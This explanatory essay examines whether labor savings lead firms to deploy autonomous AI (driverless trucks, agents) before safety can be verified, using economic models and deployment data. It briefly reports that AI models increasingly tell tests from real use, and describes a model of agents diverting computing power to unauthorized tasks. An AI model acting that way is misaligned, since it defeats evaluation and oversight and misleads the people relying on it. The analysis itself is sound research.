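# Do labor savings push autonomous AI into the domains where safety is hardest to verify?

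## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Autonomous AI takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. A letter-drafting tool at the UK's Department for Education (DfE) falls outside that definition. A staff member copies an incoming letter into the tool, then edits, rewrites or accepts the reply it proposes, according to the department's published description, *Correspondence Drafter*. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* reports that the department expects drafting time to fall from 30 minutes to one. If the draft is wrong, the staff member can fix it before anyone receives it.

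By contrast, nobody reviews a driverless truck's decision to brake before it brakes. The truck can also save more money, because it replaces a driver's pay and benefits rather than half an hour of a clerk's day. In July 2026 the American company Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks, and its partner Roush was aiming to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

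Labor savings are the pay and benefits a firm avoids by employing fewer workers or none, including workers who supervise the AI. Firms gain most from autonomy where human work is expensive, and the safety of some of that work is hard to show in advance. If savings determine where firms use autonomous AI first, they may deploy it in those domains before there is evidence that it is safe.

### Assistance, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

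An AI "deployment" can mean any of three arrangements. Under assistance, the AI supplies advice or a draft, and a person carries out or approves every consequential action. Under supervised autonomy, the AI acts by itself most of the time, while a person approves the risky steps or watches and can interrupt. Under full autonomy, no person can stop an individual action before it takes effect. The letter drafter is an example of assistance. A driverless truck is fully autonomous, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it may drive alone.

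Engineers have used finer scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the SAE levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use now. AI agents are AI models with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for them by the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can do little except watch.

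Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. This matters here because if autonomy came automatically with capability, firms would have no choice for labor savings to influence.

Full autonomy is still the exception. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate how much of the work in 18,796 task descriptions an agent could take over. They estimate that agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that fill 35.2% of working time worldwide, but all of it in tasks that fill only 2.5%. These estimates cover what is technically feasible for software without a body, so they exclude trucks and do not show what employers have done.

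Data on real use point the same way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined about a million actions by agents running on the company's models. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, without seeing everything customers had built around the agents. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

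### Three parts that can fail separately

Safety verification means producing evidence, before or during use, that serious failures are rarer than a stated level. A use reaches readiness when someone has done this and the evidence meets the level. Deployment order is the sequence in which domains, and tasks within them, pass from human to autonomous operation. With those terms in place, the claim comes to this:

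1. Labor savings predict deployment order better than readiness does.
2. Large savings and difficult verification tend to occur in the same domains.
3. The first serious failures therefore occur in those domains.

A serious failure here means that an autonomous system took an action, rather than only giving advice, and the action caused death, grave injury, or large and irreversible loss.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest to a published argument for the claim. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and data accumulate, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. Some tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify. The paper calls this region the Runaway Risk Zone. Deploying an unverified system there can be in a firm's own interest, because the firm keeps the gains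 while other people bear part of the risk. The model is theoretical, and whether a given firm faces such incentives depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for.

Catalini and colleagues' model also gives a reason why labor savings and difficulty of verification might go together. It puts the cost of verifying a task at *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the wage of the expert who checks it, *t* is the time until the true result shows, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. Experience makes checking faster but also raises the wage. If the wage rises faster than the speed, checking costs most in the fields where labor costs most. This conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and some jobs don't fit the pattern. Programmers are well paid, yet a test suite can check much of their work in seconds, while night staff in care homes are badly paid and the quality of their work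 is very hard to check.

Each part of the claim can fail independently. If savings determine which work is automated first, but the largest savings are in work that is easy to check, firms would mostly deploy AI where it is fairly safe. If expensive work is hard to check, but firms, insurers and regulators hold AI back until the evidence is in, the overlap between high savings and difficult verification would do little harm. Even if both of these parts are right, the first deaths or ruinous losses could come from somewhere else, such as a cheap, routine task that agents perform a billion times a year without anyone worrying about it.

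Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. Deployment order should be tested on tasks where savings are high but readiness is low, or the reverse, by comparing the date each task stopped needing human approval with the date its safety evidence reached the required level. Testing the overlap requires two rankings of the same tasks, made independently, one by the wages at stake and one by the difficulty of verification. Testing the prediction about failures requires the rate of serious failures per agent action in each domain, since a raw count would mostly reflect where agents act most.

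### What makes safety hard to verify

Verification cost is the money, time and expert attention needed to produce safety evidence or to check outputs one by one. It tends to rise as checks go deeper. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes how the first checks usually catch conspicuous errors, while deeper ones require someone to redo the calculation, consult outside sources or bring in a specialist. Five features of a domain raise this cost.

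**Rare events.** The failures that matter most may hardly ever happen, so a clean record proves little. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, worked out how little. If a vehicle gets through any one mile without a fatality with probability *R*, it gets through *n* miles with probability *R*ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the vehicle is at least that reliable, it must drive

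*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

miles without a death. American drivers were killing or being killed at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence the formula gives 275 million miles, which would keep a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for about 12.5 years. One death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would do.

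Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. The robotaxi company Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But Waymo gathered those miles in service, carrying passengers in cities, so they are weak evidence of how a loaded truck would perform on a highway.

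If only large-scale use can establish a fatality rate, then every driverless vehicle enters service before it has been shown to be ready by that measure, whatever its owner's motives. A fair test of the claim therefore has to use a standard that evidence could have met before deployment. Injury rates are one candidate. Simulation and track tests might supply others, although Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain even with better methods.

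Safety is hard to verify when outcomes are delayed or hidden. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Until the result arrives, a bad system and a good one look alike. Some failures also stay hidden because the test itself changes the behavior. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities escape detection.

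Safety evidence collected under one set of conditions may not hold under another. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that a self-driving vehicle's operating domain is too large to test exhaustively. The argument for safety therefore has to be partly statistical, and statistics gathered in one season, market or hospital may not hold in the next. Software updates add to the problem because the existing record covers the old version.

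Testing an autonomous system by itself misses how others respond to it. Other drivers react to a truck, other traders react to an order, and nurses who come to trust a machine stop double-checking it.

**Irreversible acts** raise the level of evidence a careful operator would want, because nobody can learn from a mistake and then undo it. They don't make failure rates harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents act by themselves, which leaves people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm, and that current techniques do not bring failure rates down to what many high-stakes settings require.

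The table scores three domains on these features, assuming full autonomy. The scores are judgments, and tasks within each domain vary widely.

| Source of difficulty | Freight | Trading | Clinical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare events | High | High | Medium |
| Delayed or hidden outcomes | Low | Medium | High |
| Changing conditions | Medium | High | Medium |
| Interaction with other actors | Medium | High | Medium |
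| Irreversible acts | High | Medium | High |

A truck crash is obvious within seconds, while a missed tumor may go unnoticed for years. Trading scores high on interaction because a trading program's environment is mostly other traders and their programs. Adding up the columns would be misleading because a single "high" can be enough to make verification fail.

### Rival explanations of the order

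The simplest alternative explanation is that AI takes over work when it becomes technically able to do it, and that wages matter little. If so, AI should enter new domains soon after better models appear, whether the work is well paid or badly paid.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) provides some support for the claim. It compared about 888,000 published instruction files for AI agents with descriptions of the tasks in American occupations. A measure of whether existing AI tools could greatly speed up an occupation's tasks accounted, on its own, for 44% of the variation in how closely the files matched those tasks. Wages and education together accounted for 35%. Higher pay still went with a closer match after controlling for what the tools could do, except in occupations that need a master's degree or more, where the relationship reversed. But the files only show what enthusiasts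 have built and shared, not whether anyone lets the agents run unsupervised. The study also has no measure of safety evidence, so it can't settle whether labor savings influence where autonomous AI is used more than evidence of safety does.

Something besides capability seems to be limiting the autonomy of AI agents. In Anthropic's data, the longest stretches of unattended work by its coding agent nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, but they grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. The company concluded that people give agents less latitude than the models can handle.

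AI might spread first to the work that is easiest to check. Wei argues that AI becomes good first at tasks with quick, objective, repeatable checks, because developers can train it most effectively on them. Buyers also have reason to prefer these tasks, since they can see at once whether the product works. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. If this hypothesis is right, expensive work that is slow to check will be automated later, however large the wage bill.

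Work can be easy to check and still far from ready for autonomous AI, because checking an output means looking at one result, while verifying safety also involves failures that have not shown up yet. Anyone can confirm that a truck arrived with its load intact, but a thousand such arrivals leave its fatality rate almost unknown. Firms that judge readiness by how easily they can check the output may therefore believe they have established that a system is safe when they have not.

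Regulatory permission could also explain where autonomous AI is deployed. If it does, the same truck, with the same wages at stake and the same safety record, should start work on different dates in different states. California issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By then, Aurora had covered hundreds of thousands of miles elsewhere. Professional licensing works in a similar way. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give the example of radiology, where an AI model can speed up a radiologist's report but cannot sign it.

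Legal permission may not be a fully independent rival explanation, however. Days before the permits came out, the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had sued to have California's rules repealed. Companies that want the savings press for permission and workers who would lose their jobs press against it, so wages can affect when permission is granted. Safety evidence can also affect the timing, if the regulator asked for any.

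Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, but this doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict that agents would start there. Programmers are expensive, models write code well, tests check much of it quickly, and the law seldom requires a licensed human to sign it. Work that is expensive, slow to check and legally restricted is more informative, because high wages should lead to early use of autonomous AI, while slow checking and legal restrictions should prevent it.

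## When does it pay to remove the human before safety is shown?

A firm deciding whether to run a task without people weighs the wages it would save against three costs. Let *L* be the labor savings over a year, *K* the yearly cost of the AI, *V* the verification cost, and *H* the expected harm over and above what human workers would cause. The firm pays for only part of that harm, through lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers. Call that part *θ*, the internalized share of harm. Autonomy pays the firm when

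*L* > *K* + *V* + *θH*

Society bears all of the harm, whoever ends up paying, so autonomy benefits society only when

*L* > *K* + *V* + *H*

Some deployments benefit the firm but leave society worse off. For example, suppose a system saves 100 a year after the costs of the AI and of verification, but causes expected harm of 160 a year. A firm that bears a quarter of that harm, or 40, gains 60 a year, while society loses 60.

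*H* can also be negative. Human drivers fall asleep and clerks mistype figures, so a system that sometimes fails may still do less damage than the people it replaces. The second condition counts saved wages as a gain to society, which overstates the gain if the displaced workers don't find work of equal value.

### When the more dangerous domain goes first

Suppose autonomous AI could take over two domains, and firms bear a quarter of the harm in each.

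| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, net of AI and verification costs | 100 | 150 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 120 |
| Harm the firm bears | 5 | 30 |
| Gain to the firm | 95 | 120 |
| Gain to society | 80 | 30 |

Firms start with B, although society would gain more from A. Both domains are worth automating in the end, so the order matters only if firms can't automate both at once, for example because of a shortage of engineers, or if lessons from one domain would make the other safer.

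B saves 50 more than A and does 100 more harm. Firms prefer B whenever its extra savings exceed their share of the extra harm. Society prefers A whenever the extra savings fall short of all the extra harm. Writing *N* for net savings, the order reverses when

*θ*(*H*ʙ − *H*ᴀ) < *N*ʙ − *N*ᴀ < *H*ʙ − *H*ᴀ

In the example, the inequality is 25 < 50 < 100. The range narrows as *θ* rises. When *θ* is one half, the firm gains 90 from either domain. Above that, it starts with A, and when *θ* reaches one, the range is empty. Very large savings also end the reversal. If B saved 220, society would gain 100 from it and should start there too, so early automation of a dangerous domain doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

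Firms may internalize a larger share of the harm in one domain than in another. If they paid for all of the harm in A but only a tenth of it in B, they would bear 20 in A and 12 in B, and would start with B instead of A even if both saved the same amount in wages. Early automation of a dangerous domain could therefore result from either high labor savings or weak liability.

### What it costs to wait

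Suppose a year of testing would let the developer fix enough faults to cut B's expected harm from 120 a year to 20. This comparison ignores the cost of the tests and any discounting of the future. A firm that starts at once and never tests gains 120 a year. A firm that tests first gains nothing for a year and 145 in each later year, so testing first pays only if the firm plans at least six years ahead. Society gains 30 a year if the firm starts at once and 130 a year, after a year's delay, if it tests first, so testing leaves society better off by the end of the second year.

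If the firm can test the system while using it, the case for waiting looks weaker. The firm would gain 120 in the first year and 145 afterwards, and even society would lose 30 if the firm waited. There is still reason to wait if early use could cause irreversible damage, or if firms would find it hard to bring the human back.

### Learning about a disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) build irreversibility into a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors (a "disaster" in the model). Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If it does, some sectors can return to the old technology and others are stuck with the new one.

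Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). If *μ* starts at 20% and a coming disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without one.

Society should switch sector *i* to the new technology when

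*αᵢQₙ − Qₒ > μληᵢ × ( Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δᵢ − αᵢ)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ) )*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Qₒ*, *Qₙ* | Quality of the old and new technologies |
| *gₒ*, *gₙ* | Growth rates of those qualities |
| *αᵢ* | How much the new technology's quality yields in sector *i* |
| *μ* | Current probability that a disaster is coming |
| *λ* | Arrival rate of the disaster, if one is coming |
| *ηᵢ* | Probability that sector *i* cannot switch back |
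| *δᵢ* | Damage to society in sector *i*, per unit of *Qₙ* |
| *ρ* | Rate at which society discounts the future |

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the chance that a disaster strikes now, times the chance that the sector can't go back, times the size of the loss. The loss is the old technology's output, which the sector gives up for good, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output. Dividing by *ρ − g* turns a growing yearly amount into its value today. The main version of the model assumes that after a disaster this damage is at least as large as the new technology's output.

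The best path is to adopt the technology slowly. In one illustration, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors can't switch back, and the initial chance of disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. In an extension where damage stays fixed, however, faster growth speeds up the best path.

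Firms face the same inequality, with private damage *γᵢ* in place of social damage *δᵢ*. Because *γᵢ* is no larger than *δᵢ*, firms adopt too early. The order in which sectors adopt is still right if private damage rises with social damage, but it is exactly the reverse of the best order if private damage falls as social damage rises. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms.

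That reversal comes from uneven liability. The model has no wages in it, but labor savings could be one source of a high *α*, and the inequality leaves room for savings to reverse the order too. If *η* is the same everywhere, rearranging the inequality shows that at any moment society should rank sectors by *α − mδ*, where

*m = μλη / (μλη + ρ − gₙ)*

Firms rank sectors by *α − mγ*. If firms bear the same share *θ* of the damage in every sector, the order reverses when a more dangerous sector's advantage in *α* is between *θm* times and *m* times its extra damage. This is the condition from the two-domain example, with damage scaled down by *m* because the disaster may never happen. With the slower growth rate from the illustration, *m* starts at about 0.26 and falls as years pass without a disaster.

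Acemoglu and Lensman let damage vary across sectors while *α* is equal, and in an appendix they let *α* vary while damage is equal, but they don't solve the case where both vary. In neither version can higher savings lead a more dangerous sector to adopt earlier, so their published results support the claim about labor savings less than the inequality does.

### Why one rule for all sectors may fail

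A tax that is the same for every sector delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt. In the two-domain example, a charge of 20 on each would leave the firm with 75 from A and 100 from B. Charging firms for the harm they don't already pay for, 15 in A and 90 in B, would make the firm's gains equal to society's.

For sectors with equal productivity, Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if private and social damage rise together. Otherwise the tax has to differ by sector and should be higher where more of the damage falls on others and where switching back is less likely. To set such taxes, a regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. A cruder rule lets the less harmful sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. As long as firms bear less than the full damage, some version of this rule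 always improves on no regulation.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that no tax on expected harm produces the best outcome, because developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are and a regulator can't see what each one believes. They propose deciding first whether a system needs a limited trial, then using the results to release or withdraw it.

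These arguments for caution depend on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about the disaster arrives at the same speed however many sectors have switched. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that faster adoption can be better if evidence comes only from use, especially if firms can reverse the adoption. Delay then produces no evidence, while faster adoption reveals both benefits and problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and disruption to education among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A truck's fatality rate is also hard to assess this way, because establishing it takes hundreds of millions of miles.

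Gans's argument supports early use, but not starting wherever wages are highest. If lessons carry over between domains, society has an extra reason to begin with A, where a failure does less harm and may still reveal faults that matter in B.

Markets may invest too little in some uses of AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert computing power from useful work to an unauthorized task, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. With a single sector, and under certain conditions, firms install too much AI. In an example with two sectors, more AI in device manufacturing makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Software agents then have more reason to do useful work, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI raises welfare if applied to one sector and lowers it if applied to the other. This result requires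 agents that respond to their firm's profits, and it disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. The example is another reason to treat sectors differently, and a reason to doubt that slowing all of them would help.

### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

Catalini and colleagues center their model on the cost of verification, which Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out. They define the cost of automating a task as the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. A firm compares this cost with the wage. It also compares the cost of verifying the work with its verification budget, which is the most it is willing to pay for checking. These two comparisons divide work into four regimes.

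| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Cheaper computing moves tasks up the table but not to the left, because checking still takes human time. Work that used to be too difficult for machines, and is still too expensive to check, moves into the Runaway Risk Zone even though nobody has learned anything new about its safety.

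Whether a firm deploys there unchecked depends on *θ*, the share of the harm it bears, because it gains only *θ* times the expected harm that a check prevents. A check that costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 60 is worth 15 to a firm that bears a quarter of the harm, so the firm pays for it. A firm that bears a tenth gains only 6 and skips it. The task, the system and the check are the same in both cases, so whether a task counts as "too expensive to verify" depends partly on how much of the harm the law makes the firm bear. Catalini and colleagues likewise find that the budget a firm chooses for checking rises with its liability, and also with the number of agents it runs. They add that checking produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use, which gives each firm a further reason to spend too little.

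Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical. They don't measure the two costs for any occupation, so we can't tell from the model how much work lies in each regime. They only sketch the part about excessive deployment, and several of their assumptions are open to doubt.

Catalini and colleagues use a verification cost that grows with the time until the true result appears, but an expert can review an investment in a day even if its outcome takes seven years to appear. They reply that whoever approves the investment is responsible for it throughout those years. The adoption condition already includes that responsibility as internalized harm, so adding it to the verification cost would count it twice.

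They also expect human expertise to shrink, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge good work. They cite a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. This is evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but not that firms have become worse at checking. Experts trained earlier could hide any decline for a long time.

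### Can checking scale?

The most important assumption is that checking cannot grow as fast as AI does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, partly supports it. People struggle to supervise an agent that acts faster than they can review or works outside their expertise. Some methods use AI to help the supervisor, but the evidence for them is mostly theoretical or comes from mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check individual steps.

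Those two fields also show that human time doesn't always limit checking. A proof checker or a test suite can run millions of times without a person doing the checking, and Catalini and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the outputs that are easy to verify. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes checking that is expensive only because nobody has built the tools from checking that requires professional judgment or knowledge of what caused an outcome. As tools improve, the cost of the first kind should stop holding back adoption, but better tools may help much less with the second.

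*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured what happens when AI models review an agent's work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one reviewer and one round of review gave 62.7% correct results at a total cost of $0.47 per attempt. Four reviewers in parallel raised this to 65.8% for $0.62, while four successive rounds reached 66.1% for $0.77. Extra review was cheap but soon stopped helping, and about a third of the attempts still failed.

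The effect also varied by model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers share blind spots with the systems they review, and assume a large penalty for this in their model without measuring it. The Terminal-Bench results fit a milder version of the warning, since review helped on average. But they cover ordinary mistakes on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

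People, too, may check less when checking takes more effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants examined AI outputs more carefully when checking was easier or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Better tools could therefore let the same number of human reviewers check more work. Nearly all of this evidence predates the agents that now work for hours at a time.

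### The supervisor's wage is part of the saving

A firm that replaces workers with AI but hires supervisors doesn't save all of the workers' pay. Suppose each AI system replaces a worker who costs 100,000 a year, and a supervisor costs 120,000. Before counting the cost of the AI, the firm loses 20,000 a year if each supervisor can watch only one system. It saves 40,000 per system if a supervisor can watch two, 88,000 if a supervisor can watch ten, and the full 100,000 with no supervisor.

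Dismissing a supervisor who watches ten systems saves 12,000 per system. Society should keep the supervisor if he or she prevents more than 12,000 of expected harm per system. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm keeps the supervisor only if the harm prevented exceeds 48,000 per system. When each supervisor watches two systems, the thresholds rise to 60,000 and 240,000. Firms therefore have the strongest incentive to drop supervision where one person can watch only a few systems, and these are often the jobs that need the closest attention.

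*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula for the cost of a case. Every decision incurs the cost of an automatic decision, each one referred to a person adds the extra cost of a human decision, and each error the agent makes alone adds a penalty. Referring fewer decisions lowers labor costs but exposes the firm to more errors.

The study applied the rule to a log of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company. Its simulated agent refers a decision to a person when the log holds too few similar cases, when past staff chose differently in similar cases, or when a lot of money is at stake. About 1.7% of decisions had fewer than 50 precedents and 12.5% had fewer than 1,000, so a firm that requires more precedents before letting the agent act alone needs far more human attention. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched what the company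 did next, so it tested imitation, and repeating a harmful habit of the company's would have scored as correct.

Automation only moves some of the work it seems to remove. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide what an agent may do, keep records of what it did, repair its mistakes and handle complaints. Firms that forget these tasks overestimate their savings. A firm can also keep a supervisor in name but assign that person too many cases to read. It then avoids most of the cost of wages and checking, but gets little of the safety.

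### Why a firm might stop short

The adoption condition treats automation as all or nothing, but firms can automate part of a job. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that partial automation is often the cheapest choice even in the long run, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. For example, if a job costs 100 a year, AI that handles 80% of it for 20 saves the firm 60. The saving falls to 45 if handling 95% costs 50, and the firm loses 20 if handling all of it costs 120.

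Li and colleagues estimated these costs for 420 tasks that involve visual judgment in 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to establish how accurate the AI would have to be. For single firms, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to such tasks, and most of the savings came from partially automating tasks.

This weakens the claim that firms will rush to remove every human, though less than it first seems. When one supplier spreads its development costs over a whole economy, as with driverless trucks and general-purpose agents, much more automation becomes worthwhile, and Li and colleagues find that the firms that adopt it usually automate most of the task. Partial automation also doesn't guarantee supervision, because a firm may give some subtasks to AI and leave the rest to its staff without anyone checking the AI's part. The high cost of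 near-perfect accuracy deters a firm only if someone insists on it.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach a different result with a simpler cost structure. In their model each extra unit of work costs the same as the last, so the firm gives the whole task to either the human or the AI, whichever is cheaper. It uses both only if they cost the same or if a rule requires some human involvement. The costs include a charge for risk, which covers mistakes, absence and turnover for human workers, and unreliability, breaches of rules and damaged reputation for AI. A firm can therefore choose an expensive worker over a cheap AI system if it fears the system's failures enough.

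Such fear can make a firm more cautious than society would want. A single crash may destroy public trust in a company and cost its owners more than the victims. If a firm expected to lose 1.3 times the harm it caused, removing the human in domain B would cost it 156 and save it 150, so it would wait, even though society would gain 30 if it went ahead.

Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. Suppose B's expected harm of 120 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 120,000, and the firm is worth 30,000. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 30, a quarter of the expected harm, even if courts always order full compensation. Insurance and capital requirements can change that figure. Without them, a small firm has the least reason to guard against the rarest and largest disasters.

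Competition also makes waiting more expensive. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to use AI only to assist people are unlikely to succeed, because competitors press each other to deploy it. A firm that waits a year in domain B gives up 120 if it keeps its customers. If a rival takes them, the firm that waited also gives up the later years' savings. If the rival has a fatal accident instead, the firm that waited learns from it without bearing its costs.

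## Does expensive labor draw automation to work that is hard to check?

If labor savings drive automation, firms should automate more when workers become scarcer or more expensive. AI agents are too new for a good test of this, but economists have tested it on machine tools, industrial robots and farm machinery, using decades of data.

### What firms do when labor costs rise

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, studied companies that invent machinery. They counted a patent as automation if it belonged to a technical category in which many patents used words such as "robot" or "numerical control". Their 1997–2011 sample covers 3,236 firms, which produced 53.5% of the world's automation patents in machinery.

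A machine maker has to consider wages where its customers are, which may be abroad. Suppose one German firm sells mostly to Italy and another mostly to Japan. If low-skill wages rise in Italy, the first firm gains a reason to invent labor-saving machines, while changes in Germany affect both firms alike. Hémous and colleagues estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented before the study period, then combined these estimates with wage data for 41 countries.

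A 1% rise in the low-skill wages paid by machine makers' customers led the makers to produce 2% to 5% more automation patents, with a two-year lag. The same firms' patents for other machinery didn't respond, so the firms weren't just inventing more of everything. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 lowered labor costs, especially for low-skill work, foreign machine makers that depended more on German customers produced fewer automation patents than those that depended on them less.

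Higher wages for skilled workers had the opposite effect and reduced automation patents by a similar amount, probably because factories need skilled people to run the machines, and higher wages make the machines more expensive to run. If everyone's pay rose together, automation patenting would stay about the same. AI could differ because it can do some skilled work itself. The researchers call for work on that question in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*.

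Labor shortages also affect which machines firms buy. Younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so these workers become scarce as a population ages. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55 with the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2014. Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio went with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period.

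Migration also affects the age of a workforce, and it may respond to technology. To rule out this explanation, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted aging from past birth rates and got a very similar result. Aging had no effect on the adoption of computers or manually operated machine tools, which don't replace the same workers.

The end of the bracero program was a more sudden shock. Until December 1964, this agreement with Mexico brought almost half a million seasonal workers a year to American farms. The US government ended it to improve wages and employment for American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used government archives to measure how heavily each state had relied on braceros, then compared farm wages before and after the program ended in states that had relied on them more and less. Wages hardly responded, although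 in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal workers, they should have risen by about 12% if farms had changed nothing else.

Clemens and colleagues attribute this largely to farms that adopted labor-saving technology or switched crops. In their model, farmers grow less of a crop when no such technology exists for it. Expensive labor therefore speeds up automation only where machines can do the work, or where inventors can soon make machines that do.

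Inventors did respond when the bracero program ended. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, found a sharp increase in patents for the crops that had relied most on braceros. The increase began right away and lasted more than fifteen years. The effect was stronger for technologies used in the most labor-intensive tasks. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to showing that labor savings determine which tasks are automated first. San also points out that the effect could limit AI, because if AI leaves more people looking for work, wages fall, and so does the reward for developing more AI.

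Together these studies are strong evidence that labor costs influence how fast firms automate a given kind of work, but they don't show that the best-paid work is automated first. The machines replaced manual workers, most of them far from the top of the pay scale, whose labor had become expensive compared with a machine. The results were also easy to check, since a buyer can inspect a weld or a crate of tomatoes. None of the studies recorded what anyone knew about the machines' safety, so they leave open whether firms would automate to save on labor when safety evidence is missing.

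### Why well-paid work might be harder to check

A patient often can't tell whether a surgeon was right to operate, even afterward. Patients therefore pay for years of training, a license and a reputation as substitutes for checking the work themselves. Such work may therefore be expensive partly because it is hard to check. But people also earn high pay for other reasons, including rare talent, danger and strong unions, and some highly paid work, such as a star striker's scoring, is easy to check.

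Checking may also require an expert who could have done the job. Anthropic notes that people can run and test software to see whether it works, while verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. This affects the savings in a simple way. Suppose a job takes *h* hours at an hourly wage *w*, and checking the AI's version takes a fraction *k* of that time from someone on the same pay. Before paying for the AI, the firm saves

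*wh*(1 − *k*)

Doubling the wage doubles both the saving and the cost of checking, so high pay alone doesn't make checking unaffordable. The saving disappears as the cost of checking approaches the cost of doing the work (*k* near one), as it might for a legal opinion that the checker has to research again from scratch. For code with good tests, *k* can be close to zero.

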